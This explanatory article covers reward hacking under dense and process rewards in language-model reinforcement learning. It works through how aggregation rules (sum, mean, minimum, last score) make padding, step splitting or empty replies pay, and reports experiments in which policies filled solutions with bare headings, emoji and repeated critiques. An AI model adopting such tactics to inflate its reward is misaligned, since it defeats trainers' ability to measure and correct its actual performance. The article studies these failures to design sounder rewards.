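# How language models exploit dense and intermediate rewards during training

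## What is a dense reward, and what counts as exploiting one?

A dense reward is a training signal that scores a language model's response at many points, such as after each reasoning step or at every token (a word or word fragment). It is used in reinforcement learning, where a model produces an answer, a scorer rates it, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The usual alternative is a single score for the finished response. Researchers turned to dense rewards because a single score gives little information about a long piece of reasoning. But models often learn to collect the additional rewards without doing the task any better, for instance by writing steps that score well but don't help solve the problem.

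### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In each round of training, the policy receives a prompt and writes one or more responses, sampling each token according to those probabilities. A scorer then assigns rewards. The trainer uses the rewards to compute a number for how good each token choice was, then changes the model's parameters slightly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this update as the product of that number and the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled token more likely, so a positive number makes the token more likely next time and a negative number makes it less likely.

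Most of the difficulty is in choosing that number. One candidate is the return, the total reward from a given token to the end of the response. (Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, but language-model training usually does not.) But if every response to an easy question earns 1, a return of 1 is no evidence that any particular token was a good choice. So the trainer subtracts a baseline, an estimate of what the policy would normally earn from that point. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better the choice did than usual. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the chosen token reduces noise without changing the average update.

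The two most relevant algorithms get their baselines from different sources. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which trains a value model alongside the policy to predict the return from each position. In the textbook's worked example, a short answer earns a reward of 0.73 at its end, and the value model's predictions rise from 0.45 at the first token to 0.73 at the last. Ignoring other penalties, the tokens' advantages are 0.28, 0.18, 0.11, 0.05, 0.02 and 0, so each token gets its own credit from a single reward. PPO also clips its updates. Once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction in the desired direction, such as 20%, moving it further doesn't improve the objective.

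Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, points out that a second model of similar size takes a lot of memory and compute, and that accurate predictions at every token are hard to learn when the reward usually arrives only at the last one. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response gets that advantage. If two of eight responses are right and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each token gets an advantage of about +1.7 in a right response and about −0.6 in a wrong one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

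### Outcome rewards and process reward models

An outcome reward is a single reward for the finished response. It can come from a learned model that predicts whether the answer is right, or from a rule, such as a match with the known answer. A reward that comes from a rule is called a verifiable reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a project to train open language models, introduced the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and used a reward of 10 if the check succeeded and 0 otherwise.

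The best-known source of dense rewards is the process reward model (PRM), which scores each reasoning step given the question and the steps before it. There are two usual ways to label the steps it is trained on.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The dataset, PRM800K, holds 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. The team trained its process reward model (PRM) on each solution only up to the first wrong step, so the model learned where a solution goes wrong but not how to judge the steps after that.

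In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced expensive human marking with sampling. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To measure it, they had a language model continue the solution from that step eight times and checked the final answers. Their hard estimate labels a step good if any continuation reaches the right answer, and their soft estimate is the share that do. They trained their process reward model (PRM) on the hard labels, mostly for convenience.

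In training, the step scores usually join the outcome reward instead of replacing it. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, write the objective as three terms:

α × (sum of the dense rewards) + (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − β × log(policy probability / reference probability)

The weights α and β set how much the dense rewards and the last term count. The last term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before training.

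### One solution, paid three ways

Suppose a word problem says that pencils come in boxes of 12, and that Maya buys 5 boxes, gives away 14 pencils and splits the rest equally between 2 friends. Each friend gets 23 pencils. The policy writes the four steps below, with a mistake in the second, where 60 − 14 should be 46. The scores are invented for illustration, and the step column assumes a PRM that reproduces the soft estimate exactly.

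| Step | Outcome reward | Step reward | Token reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. 5 × 12 = 60 | none | 0.875 at the last token | about 0 on every token |
| 2. 60 − 14 = 48 | none | 0.125 at the last token | about 0 on every token, but −2 on "48" |
| 3. 48 ÷ 2 = 24 | none | 0 at the last token | about 0 on every token |
| 4. The answer is 24 | 0 at the last token | 0 at the last token | about 0 on every token |

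*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) classifies rewards by where they are given in a response. An outcome reward is zero everywhere except at the end of the response, a step reward is given at the last token of each step, and a token reward is given at every token.

If GRPO uses only the outcome reward, with the same group as before, every token in this response gets an advantage of about −0.6, so the correct multiplication in step 1 is penalized as much as the slip. But most of the correct responses to the same question also contain "5 × 12 = 60", and they raise its probability again. The misplaced credit tends to cancel out over many samples, so outcome credit is more noisy than wrong, and training needs more samples.

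The step reward locates the mistake from one response, since the score drops from 0.875 to 0.125 at step 2. But that score is an estimate, whereas the answer 24 is known to be wrong. If a scorer consistently overrates a certain kind of step, more samples will not cancel the error. The labels can also be wrong. A score of 0.125 means that one continuation in eight recovered from the mistake, which is enough for the hard estimate to label step 2 as good, although a human labeller would have marked it negative.

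The trainer has to turn step scores into credit for tokens. The step-level version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* normalises all the step scores in a group, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later one. The advantage therefore depends on the number of steps as well as their scores.

### Why pay for intermediate work at all

Dense rewards matter more as responses get longer, and a four-step arithmetic problem hardly needs them. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that a response to a grade-school math problem is about 500 tokens long, while DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. For agents, which are models that act over many turns with tools, the survey cites one software-engineering setup with about 64 turns and 131,000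 tokens per task. If the task fails because of one bad tool call on turn 3, dozens of sensible later actions receive the same penalty. Working out which parts of a response deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem, and a single final score is weak evidence for solving it.

Dense rewards also help with exploration. If only the right answer is rewarded, a model that never reaches it scores zero every time and has nothing to learn from. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that must produce a particular sequence. Rewarding only the exact sequence gives no signal until the model happens to produce it, whereas a reward based on edit distance, the number of single-symbol changes still needed, increases as the model gets closer.

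Whether dense rewards help in practice is disputed. Wang and colleagues got higher accuracy from step rewards than from a learned outcome model, by about two points on grade-school problems with one 7-billion-parameter model. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested four dense-reward variants against plain GRPO with a verifiable reward, and none did better with the same training time. The verifiable reward is a harder baseline to beat because a rule that checks the answer is more accurate than a model that predicts whether it is right.

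Dense rewards come from four kinds of source. Step scorers, mainly PRMs, rate each step of a chain of reasoning. Sentence scorers rate each sentence of ordinary prose for qualities such as factual accuracy or relevance. Penalties and bonuses built into the objective apply at each token on any task. Examples are the KL penalty in PPO and the entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choice of next token uncertain. Implicit token-level rewards need no separate scorer because the trainer computes them from language models' probabilities, typically as the difference between the log-probabilities that two models give the same token.

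### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is a behaviour that raises the training reward without improving the intended result, or while harming it. It shows up when the training reward keeps rising while an independent measure of the result, one that plays no part in training, stalls or falls. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying exploits, keeps this measure independent by training the policy on an imperfect proxy for success and using the true reward only to watch for divergence. Some of the models stopped improving on the true reward and then began exploiting the proxy, while others abandoned correct solutions they had already been producing.

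Exploits can at first look like other training failures. If updates are too large or the value model is poor, the training reward fails to rise, whereas in an exploit it does rise. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes legal-reasoning models that learned to avoid committing to an answer, and concludes that the policy "optimised correctly for the wrong objective". Memorisation is harder to distinguish from an exploit, because the training reward rises while accuracy on fresh problems does not. Comparing reward and correctness on the same responses separates the two. A model that has memorised its training problems gets them right, whereas an exploiting model earns high scores on answers that are no better than before.

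A stall in accuracy is also weaker evidence of exploitation than a fall, because a small model may have reached its ceiling while a PRM goes on rewarding slightly tidier steps that may do no harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the stricter case in which true reward falls as proxy reward rises. When accuracy only stalls, someone has to read the responses to find the behaviour that raises the reward, which usually shows up as a change in length or in the number of steps.

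The independent measure needs checking as well. Singh and colleagues first used a verifier that accepted the last number in a response if the model had not boxed its answer as required. Their models gradually stopped boxing answers. A stricter verifier fixed this without lowering accuracy, so the drift did little harm, but it shows that a rule-based reward can also have gaps.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy reward as unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Over the set of all possible policies, this condition holds only if the proxy and the true reward rank every policy the same way, or if one of them is constant and therefore useless for training. That set includes many policies that training would never reach, so the result does not mean that every dense reward will be exploited.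 Whether one is exploited depends on which policies optimisation reaches.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* describes a 2023 experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues, who used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained policies against an imperfect proxy for it. The gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, then declined as the policy diverged further. A proxy can therefore be a good guide early in training and a bad one later.

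For the same reason, a scorer that works well as a judge may not work as a reward. Lightman and colleagues used their PRM to pick the best of many sampled solutions, without training a policy against it, and it picked a correct one for 78% of their test problems. Those solutions were ones the model was already likely to write. A policy trained on the scores moves towards whatever the scorer overrates, so the scorer ends up grading text unlike its own training data. When Gao and colleagues added PRM scores to the verifiable reward, the policy's accuracy was lower than with the verifiable reward alone.

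## When does a dense reward make padding or splitting pay?

A dense reward can encourage padding even if the scorer makes no mistakes. Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to a step that restates a number from the question. The score is reasonable because the step is true, but the step doesn't help solve the problem. Whether the policy gains by writing more such steps depends on how the trainer combines the step scores.

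A short calculation gives the condition. Let V be the return the policy expects from the point it has reached. Let γ (gamma) be the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step by which it arrives later. If the policy carries on with the solution, it gets V. If it first writes a padding step that earns r, and the padding changes nothing afterwards, it gets r + γV. So padding pays when

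r > (1 − γ) × V

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so adding any step with a positive score increases the return. With γ = 0.99 and V = 6, adding a padding step increases the return if the step scores above 0.06.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

This problem predates language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to stay upright and then ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward whenever the circle took it towards the goal.

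Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Every move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, one move forward and one move back earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. An agent can repeat this pair forever, so moving back and forth eventually earns more than reaching the goal. If a move back also loses 3, the pair earns −2, the same as before the bonus.

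The slides explain a 1999 paper in which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell generalised this repair. They gave every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and added to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′ the bonus

F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Researchers call this potential-based reward shaping. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the potential could be a PRM's estimate of the chance that this text leads to the right answer.

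The proof is mostly cancellation. Take a response that passes through the states s₀, s₁, … , s_N, and discount each bonus by how late it arrives. The total is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γ^(N−1) × (γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1)))

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so these terms cancel and leave γ^N × Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential of every finished response to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the prompt alone. Shaping then shifts the return of every response to a given prompt by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

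A language model can't return to an earlier state, because its text only grows. But padding leaves the text equally useful, so adding it is equivalent to going in a circle. If the padded and unpadded texts have the same potential Φ, the padding step earns γΦ − Φ, which is zero without discounting and slightly negative with discounting when Φ is positive. If the scorer wrongly gives the padded text a higher potential, the padding earns an immediate bonus, but later rewards in the response cancel it.

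The potential therefore doesn't have to be accurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that shaping preserves the ordering of policies under any potential, provided that all final states have potential zero. An accurate potential speeds up learning. Klassen notes that if Φ equals the best return achievable from each state, the best shaped return from every state becomes zero, which makes learning easy. Shaping also meets the strict condition that Skalse and colleagues proved for an unhackable proxy, since it ranks all policies as the original reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their companion result that, on a finite set of policies, looser unhackable proxies also exist, apart from degenerate cases.

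### One flawed solution under five rules

With most step rewards, the trainer adds up the scores, averages them or takes the lowest, rather than using potential differences. *VersaPRM* (2025), which builds a PRM for subjects beyond mathematics, defines three ways to turn step scores into one number for a solution: the minimum, the last score and the average. The table adds the sum, and the sum after subtracting 1 from every score to make them all negative. The scores are illustrative. The original solution has three good steps and a wrong fourth one.

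| Response | Sum | Sum of (score − 1) | Mean | Minimum | Last score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original: 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 2.9 | −1.1 | 0.725 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Correct solution: four steps at 0.9 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Original, then six padding steps at 0.9 | 8.3 | −1.7 | 0.83 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Original, each good step split in two | 5.6 | −1.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Original, merged into one step at 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
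| One empty opening sentence at 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

**Summing positive scores** rewards extra segments. Six padding steps raise the wrong solution's total from 2.9 to 8.3, more than twice that of the correct one. Adding a reward for the right answer doesn't necessarily fix this. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues gave step scores a weight of 1 and a correct answer a weight of 5. With those weights, six padding steps add 5.4, more than the 5 for a correct answer. If correcting the fourth step also raises its score to 0.9, the correct solution totals 8.6, and the wrong one needs a seventh padding step to overtake it, at 9.2.

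Padding has an even larger advantage over correctness when the policy is unsure of the answer. One padding step earns 0.9 almost every time, as much as raising the chance of a right answer by 18 percentage points (0.18 × 5). A policy can learn to pad in a few updates, whereas gaining 18 points of accuracy on hard problems may take a whole training run or never happen. The KL penalty does little to discourage padding at these settings. With its weight at 0.1, a padding step still increases the net reward until the policy is about 8,000 times as likely to write it as the reference model is.

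The trainer's baseline doesn't stop padding from growing either. If all eight responses in a group contain six padding steps, the padding cancels out when the trainer subtracts the group's average reward. But if one response contains seven, it scores higher than the others, the update favours it, and the next group contains a little more padding. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the underlying problem to the range of possible returns. The largest possible return grows with the number of steps when step scores are summed, but stays within the range of a single score when the return is their minimum.

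A fixed penalty per step cannot separate padding from useful steps when both score 0.9. At a penalty of 0.5, each padding step in the example still adds 0.4. A penalty above 0.9 gives padding a negative net reward, but does the same to every useful step that scores 0.9. Gao and colleagues tested a length penalty on artificial solutions, made by adding nonsense steps to a correct solution or repeating parts of it. The padded versions could still earn more than the correct original. Normalising the rewards for length also failed once the last sentence was repeated often enough.

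**Sums of negative scores** favor solutions with fewer segments. If every score is lowered by 1, each padding step reduces the total by 0.1, and merging the whole solution into one bad step raises the total from −1.1 to −0.8. The empty sentence scores highest, at −0.05. Multiplying scores between 0 and 1 has the same bias, because the logarithm of the product is a sum of negative numbers. Gao and colleagues' clipping method also falls into this category, because it caps step rewards at zero.

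**Means** reward adding easy steps, because any step that scores above the current mean raises it, whether or not the step helps. In the table, padding raises the wrong solution's mean from 0.725 to 0.83, but adding steps that score 0.9 can never raise it above the correct solution's 0.9. Means also reward splitting good steps and merging bad ones. Splitting the wrong solution's good steps raises its mean to 0.8. In a solution with two steps at 0.9 and two at 0.2, merging the bad pair into one step at 0.2 raises the mean from 0.55 to about 0.67.

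**Dividing by the number of steps** rewards merging steps whenever the total reward does not grow with the number of steps. Cheng and colleagues found this with a method in which a response's total reward stays close to its lowest step score, however many steps it has. One version used a baseline that subtracted, at every step, the average reward per step of the other responses to the same prompt. If that average is 0.1 and two responses both total 0.6, the one with four steps loses 0.1 four times and keeps 0.2, while the one with a single step keeps 0.5. The policy eventually wrote everything as one very long step.

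Using the **minimum** step score as the reward favors replies that say nothing that can be wrong. Padding and splitting don't raise the minimum, and each extra step is another chance of a low score. A single empty sentence scored at 0.95 beats even the correct solution. Adding 5 for a right answer reverses this only if the policy solves the problem often enough. If every attempt scores like either the correct row or the original row, the policy must succeed more than about 13% of the time. On harder problems, the empty sentence still gets a higher reward on average. Cheng and colleagues saw policies end up with replies such as "Thank you."

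When the reward is **the last step's score**, it depends only on how the response ends. For example, adding one harmless closing remark to a wrong solution raises its reward from 0.2 to 0.9.

Rewarding each kind of progress only once limits the total reward but doesn't prevent exploitation. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions that language models write for reinforcement-learning agents, distinguishes bonuses that repeat at every step from one-time milestone bonuses. Repeated bonuses can favour long episodes or delay the finish. A one-time bonus can't accumulate this way, but it can still change which episodes earn the most.

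### A sentence reward that splitting cannot raise

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used a dense reward whose intermediate terms cancel when summed. They trained GPT-2 large, an early language model, to continue web text that tends to draw out toxic replies. They scored toxicity with Perspective, a classifier that rates text from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic). The reward for each sentence was the toxicity of the text before it minus the toxicity of the text including it.

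Suppose the score is 0.10 before the first sentence, and three sentences take it to 0.10, 0.60 and 0.55. Each sentence earns the score before it minus the score after it, so the rewards are 0, −0.50 and +0.05. They total −0.45, which is the starting score minus the final score (0.10 − 0.55). If the policy splits the second sentence in two, so that the score rises first to 0.30 and then to 0.60, the halves earn −0.20 and −0.30, and the total is the same. An extra sentence that doesn't change the score earns nothing.

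In general, the sentence rewards add up to the toxicity of the starting text minus the toxicity of the whole text. If the classifier reads the prompt, the starting text is the prompt. In the formula that Wu and colleagues print, the classifier reads only the generated sentences, so the starting text is empty. The policy can't change the starting score in either case. Wu and colleagues compared this reward with a whole-text reward of 1 minus the toxicity of the full output. Without discounting, the two rewards differ by a constant, so they have the same best policy. The sentence-level reward only adds information about where the toxicity came in.

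The sentence reward seems to have helped. Wu and colleagues sampled four outputs per prompt and kept the toxicity score of the most toxic one. These scores averaged 0.081 with the sentence reward, 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.192 for the untrained model. Fluency also held up better with the sentence reward. Perplexity, which is higher when a larger language model assigns the text a lower probability, was 9.77, compared with 11.75 for the whole-text reward. However, Perspective scored toxicity in both training and evaluation, so the evaluation would miss toxic text that Perspective wrongly scores as harmless. The 48-token limit on outputs also left little room for padding.

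Cancellation doesn't protect against dilution, either. In the example, the third sentence earned 0.05 because it made the text as a whole look less toxic. If polite sentences reliably lower the classifier's score for a toxic passage, the policy gains by adding them. It would gain just as much under the whole-text reward, so the problem comes from the classifier rather than the density of the reward. The relevance and factuality rewards in the same paper don't cancel, because they score each segment separately.

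### Where the cancellation breaks

The theorem requires the potential to be zero at the end of the episode. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One earns 100 and has a potential of 10; the other earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the first earns 100 + 10γ and entering the second earns 1,000γ, so the worthless state earns more for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. This error can affect language models because every finished response is a different final state. Grześ adds that the potential must be zero wherever an episode stops, including a cut-off after a fixed number of steps. If a trainer cuts a response off at the token limit and leaves its last potential in place, the policy keeps the shaping reward it has accumulated, and rambling to the limit can earn more reward than finishing with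 a wrong answer.

Mismatched discounting also rewards padding, but less strongly. *Length Value Model* (2026), which builds a potential from a model of response length, notes that the bonus and the return must use the same discount factor. Suppose the trainer gives the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the bonus but discounts returns at γ = 0.99. Then each step spent at potential Φ adds an extra (1 − γ)Φ before discounting. Fifty padding steps at a potential of 0.9 add about 0.36 in total, compared with about 36 if the trainer rewarded the score itself at each step. The incentive is a hundred times weaker but still favours longer text.

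PPO's credit assignment can leave a larger gap. The advantage formula that Wu and colleagues use has a second factor, λ (lambda), that shrinks the weight of later rewards. At γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a reward 40 tokens away counts for about 13% of its size. If a sentence raises the potential by 0.3 and the policy loses that gain 40 tokens later, the sentence gets credit of 0.3 and blame of about 0.04. If the value model already predicts the drop, it subtracts the missing amount at once and the credit is correct. Early in training it usually can't, so temporary gains get too much credit.

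In GRPO, normalisation can bring back the incentive to pad. The step-level version in *DeepSeekMath* centres step rewards by subtracting their average across the group. In the toxicity example the three sentences average −0.15, so a neutral sentence receives about +0.15 instead of zero, and padding again raises the total reward. Normalising only the total for each response avoids this. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, takes the difference between two potentials as its process signal. It uses the theorem only as a soundness argument, because GRPO normalises the signal across the group and the potentials only approximate the true value of a state.

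Sources disagree about what happens when the scorer changes during training. *Length Value Model* recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential and the policy change together. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on a 2012 extension by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko that covers potentials that vary over time. A change is harmless when the added rewards still cancel, which requires the trainer to subtract the same value on leaving a state that it added on entering. A trainer that scores each whole response with one version of the scorer meets this condition even if it updates the scorer between rounds. The update can still affect the rest of the system, such as a value model that learned from the old scores. Bahrpeyma's (2026) review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in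 Reinforcement Learning*, finds little theory on how changing signals interact with learned value estimates.

The effect of a scorer's errors depends on whether its final score stays in the total reward. If the potential is zero at the end, a wrong scorer can't change which policy is best, but it can steer learning badly for a while. Because training stops long before it reaches the best policy (Cheng and colleagues ran 500 to 1,000 steps), a bad potential can still leave a worse model. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats shaping as an ideal that suggests what a good credit signal looks like, because the true value function is unknown. This is more cautious than the theorem requires. If the scorer's final score stays in the total, as in the toxicity reward, its errors become part of the objective. If the base reward is itself a learned model,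 shaping preserves the policy that is best under that model, even where that model is wrong.

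## How do policies collect process rewards by repeating reasoning steps?

When a reward sums positive step scores, any extra step increases it. In 2024, Gao and colleagues published the first detailed record of a language model learning to exploit this. They trained one small model under three different rewards and examined what it wrote, then padded correct solutions by hand to find out which kinds of repetition each reward favours.

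### Responses that dwindle to emoji

The policy was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The researchers trained it with PPO for five passes through a set of mathematics questions and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. All three runs rewarded a correct final answer. One used no other reward, one added a learned outcome model's score, and one added a PRM's score at the end of every step.

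The PRM started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as the policy. For its training data, the larger Qwen2-7B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the researchers kept the questions with both right and wrong solutions. Qwen2-7B-Instruct then labelled each step using *Math-Shepherd*'s hard estimate, continuing the solution eight times from that step.

Adding the outcome model changed little. Adding the PRM made responses much longer, with more steps, while accuracy fell to 11% after the first pass, far below the untrained model's 25%. As the responses grew, some steps shrank to a single word or an emoji.

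One sample answers a question about the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. Its first five steps are bare headings, such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", with no pattern or formula after them. The PRM scored them between 0.93 and 0.98. Near the end, the policy wrote an emoji, which scored 0.20, and the words "ready" and "nothing", which scored 0.12 and 0.13. The response had a return of 146.42. A correct answer was worth 5 and no step could score above 1, so the policy must have written more than 140 steps.

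The published sample only partly supports Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the PRM cannot recognise meaningless repetition as poor. The PRM rated the headings as almost certainly correct, but it scored the emoji and stray words low enough that a filter based on it would have rejected them. The trainer added the scores up, so even a step scoring 0.12 earned the policy more than stopping. A response made only of steps scoring 0.15 would need over 900 of them to match the sample's return, so most of the steps omitted from the published sample probably scored much higher.

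The KL penalty does little to prevent padding that scores 0.9, but it should have discouraged the low-scoring steps. At this experiment's penalty weight of 0.1, a step scoring 0.12 increases the net reward only while the policy is less than about 3.3 times as likely to write it as the reference model is. But after a hundred short steps, a language model tends to predict another one, so the reference model may also give such steps a high probability late in a padded response. The penalty would then be weakest in the responses with the most padding.

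### Padding a correct solution by hand

The policy's accuracy and writing changed together during training, so the training run doesn't isolate what the reward favours. Gao and colleagues therefore padded correct solutions without changing the answer. The original and padded solutions earn the same reward for the right answer, so any difference in return comes from the step scores.

In the worked example, Tom wants to keep at least half of 220 baseball cards and share the rest equally among five brothers. The original solution reaches 110 in three steps. One padded version adds "Step done", "Step end" and "Step show" after the solution. Another repeats the middle step, which calculates how many cards remain, and a third repeats the closing line, "The answer is: 110". With plain step scores, the versions with the added nonsense and the repeated middle step both got a much higher return than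 the original.

A length penalty did not fix this. The formula in the paper subtracts k × c from the score of the k-th step, where c is a constant, so later steps lose more. If every step scores 0.9 and c is 0.05, each step up to the 17th still has a positive net reward. A three-step solution totals 2.4, and adding fourteen copies of a step raises the total to 7.65, a gain of 5.25, which is more than the reward for a correct answer. A larger c would stop the padding earlier, but it would also penalise solutions to problems that need many steps.

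Length normalisation divides each step's score by the number of steps, so the return becomes the mean score. Adding nonsense steps usually lowers the mean, because they score below it. Repeating the closing line can raise the mean, because a true statement of the answer may well score above the rest of the solution. If three steps score 0.7 and the closing line scores 0.95, the mean is about 0.76, and nine more copies of the line raise it to 0.89. This gain is small, equivalent to about 2.6 percentage points of accuracy when a correct answer earns a reward of 5. Normalisation therefore greatly weakens the incentive to repeat steps but doesn't remove it.

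Gao and colleagues did not train a policy with either of these corrections. The hand-made solutions show that some padded text would earn more, but a policy might never find that text, or might gain too little from it to start producing it. With the plain sum, a policy did find the padding.

### Why a step scorer gives padding high marks

A process reward model (PRM) estimates whether a step is correct, and a repeated step usually is. The PRM also receives the earlier steps as input, so it could in principle detect a copy. But its training labels don't indicate whether a step was needed, so training does little to make it score a copy lower.

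Automatic labels make the problem worse. Suppose a solution to the baseball-card question repeats the step that finds 110 remaining cards. The model that continues the solution has the same facts as before, so it reaches the right answer about as often, and the repeated step gets a positive label. The same probably holds for "Step done", which a capable model can ignore. Even a PRM that reproduced these labels perfectly would give padding high scores, so more training data of the same kind wouldn't help. A human labeller could instead mark a redundant step as neutral, but this would only help if the trainer gave neutral steps no reward.

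The process reward model (PRM) was trained on ordinary solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model. These seldom contain a hundred one-word steps, so the PRM's scores for such text are unreliable.

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that a step should be scored by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer, rather than by its correctness. The proposal builds on the idea of a potential function, and a separate model estimates the chance by continuing the solution. A copied step then earns about zero. The paper also warns that punishing all repetition could do harm, because a model may need trivial or repetitive steps to find a correct solution, for example to restate a result before using it.

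*SophiaVL-R1* (2025), which trains models to reason about images, argues for scoring the reasoning as a whole, partly because a policy could collect extra reward by repeating valid steps, but it does not test this experimentally. Policies can also pad individual steps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that step length distorts PRM scores.

### What other groups found with process rewards

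*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Intermediate steps are also hard to check for correctness, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, using a PRM in training "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the PRM to keep up takes more compute and complicates training. DeepSeek still considers PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search.

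This evidence is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. The report gives no data on the attempt and doesn't describe what the policy did. For reward hacking, it cites Leo Gao and colleagues' work on imperfect reward models, which did not use step rewards. It also says that its failures do not rule the approach out. "Inevitably" is too strong as well, because *Math-Shepherd* improved accuracy by training on step scores, and training was stable with the modified step rewards of Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues.

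The groups may disagree partly because they trained for different lengths of time. When Gao and colleagues normalised the step scores, accuracy held up for two passes through the data and dropped sharply from the third, so a shorter run would have looked like a success.

Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, trained OPT-1.3B, an early open model, against a PRM built on human step labels. They combined the step scores by taking the average, the product, the highest or the lowest, and gave the result as a single reward at the last token. All four variants lowered accuracy on MATH, although using the highest score raised accuracy on grade-school problems by a third in relative terms. They do not report any repetition, which is consistent with their scoring rules, since none lets the reward grow without limit as steps are added. But they also give no response lengths,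 and their models solved few problems. Their result does show that a process reward can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to step count.

Repetition also occurs outside mathematics. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to compare two responses and write a critique before choosing the better one. The process reward measured how well the critique matched a human reviewer's. Late in training, the model wrote very long responses that repeated identical critiques, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. For their main experiments, they used a process reward that counts both coverage (the share of the reviewer's points that the critique includes) and precision. Rewarding coverage alone tended to produce reward hacking, and coverage never falls when a critique gets longer.

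*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) has an exact check of the process, so it can separate the effect of the scorer from the effect of process rewards themselves. Training a policy on the exact check for 150 steps raised its score on unseen cases from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. Training the same policy on a deliberately weakened check raised its score on that check to 0.940, while its true score fell to 0.667. The result concerns lenient scorers in general and suggests that process rewards can work well when the scorer is accurate.

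### Repetition when length itself earns reward

Models can also become repetitive without a PRM. *DeepSeek-R1* describes early experiments in which models of 7 and 16 billion parameters became repetitive as their responses grew longer and did not get better at competition problems. It does not attribute this to a reward, so long, repetitive text is not enough to identify an exploit. The PRM run is convincing evidence of one because the same policy, when trained only on correct answers, did not inflate its steps.

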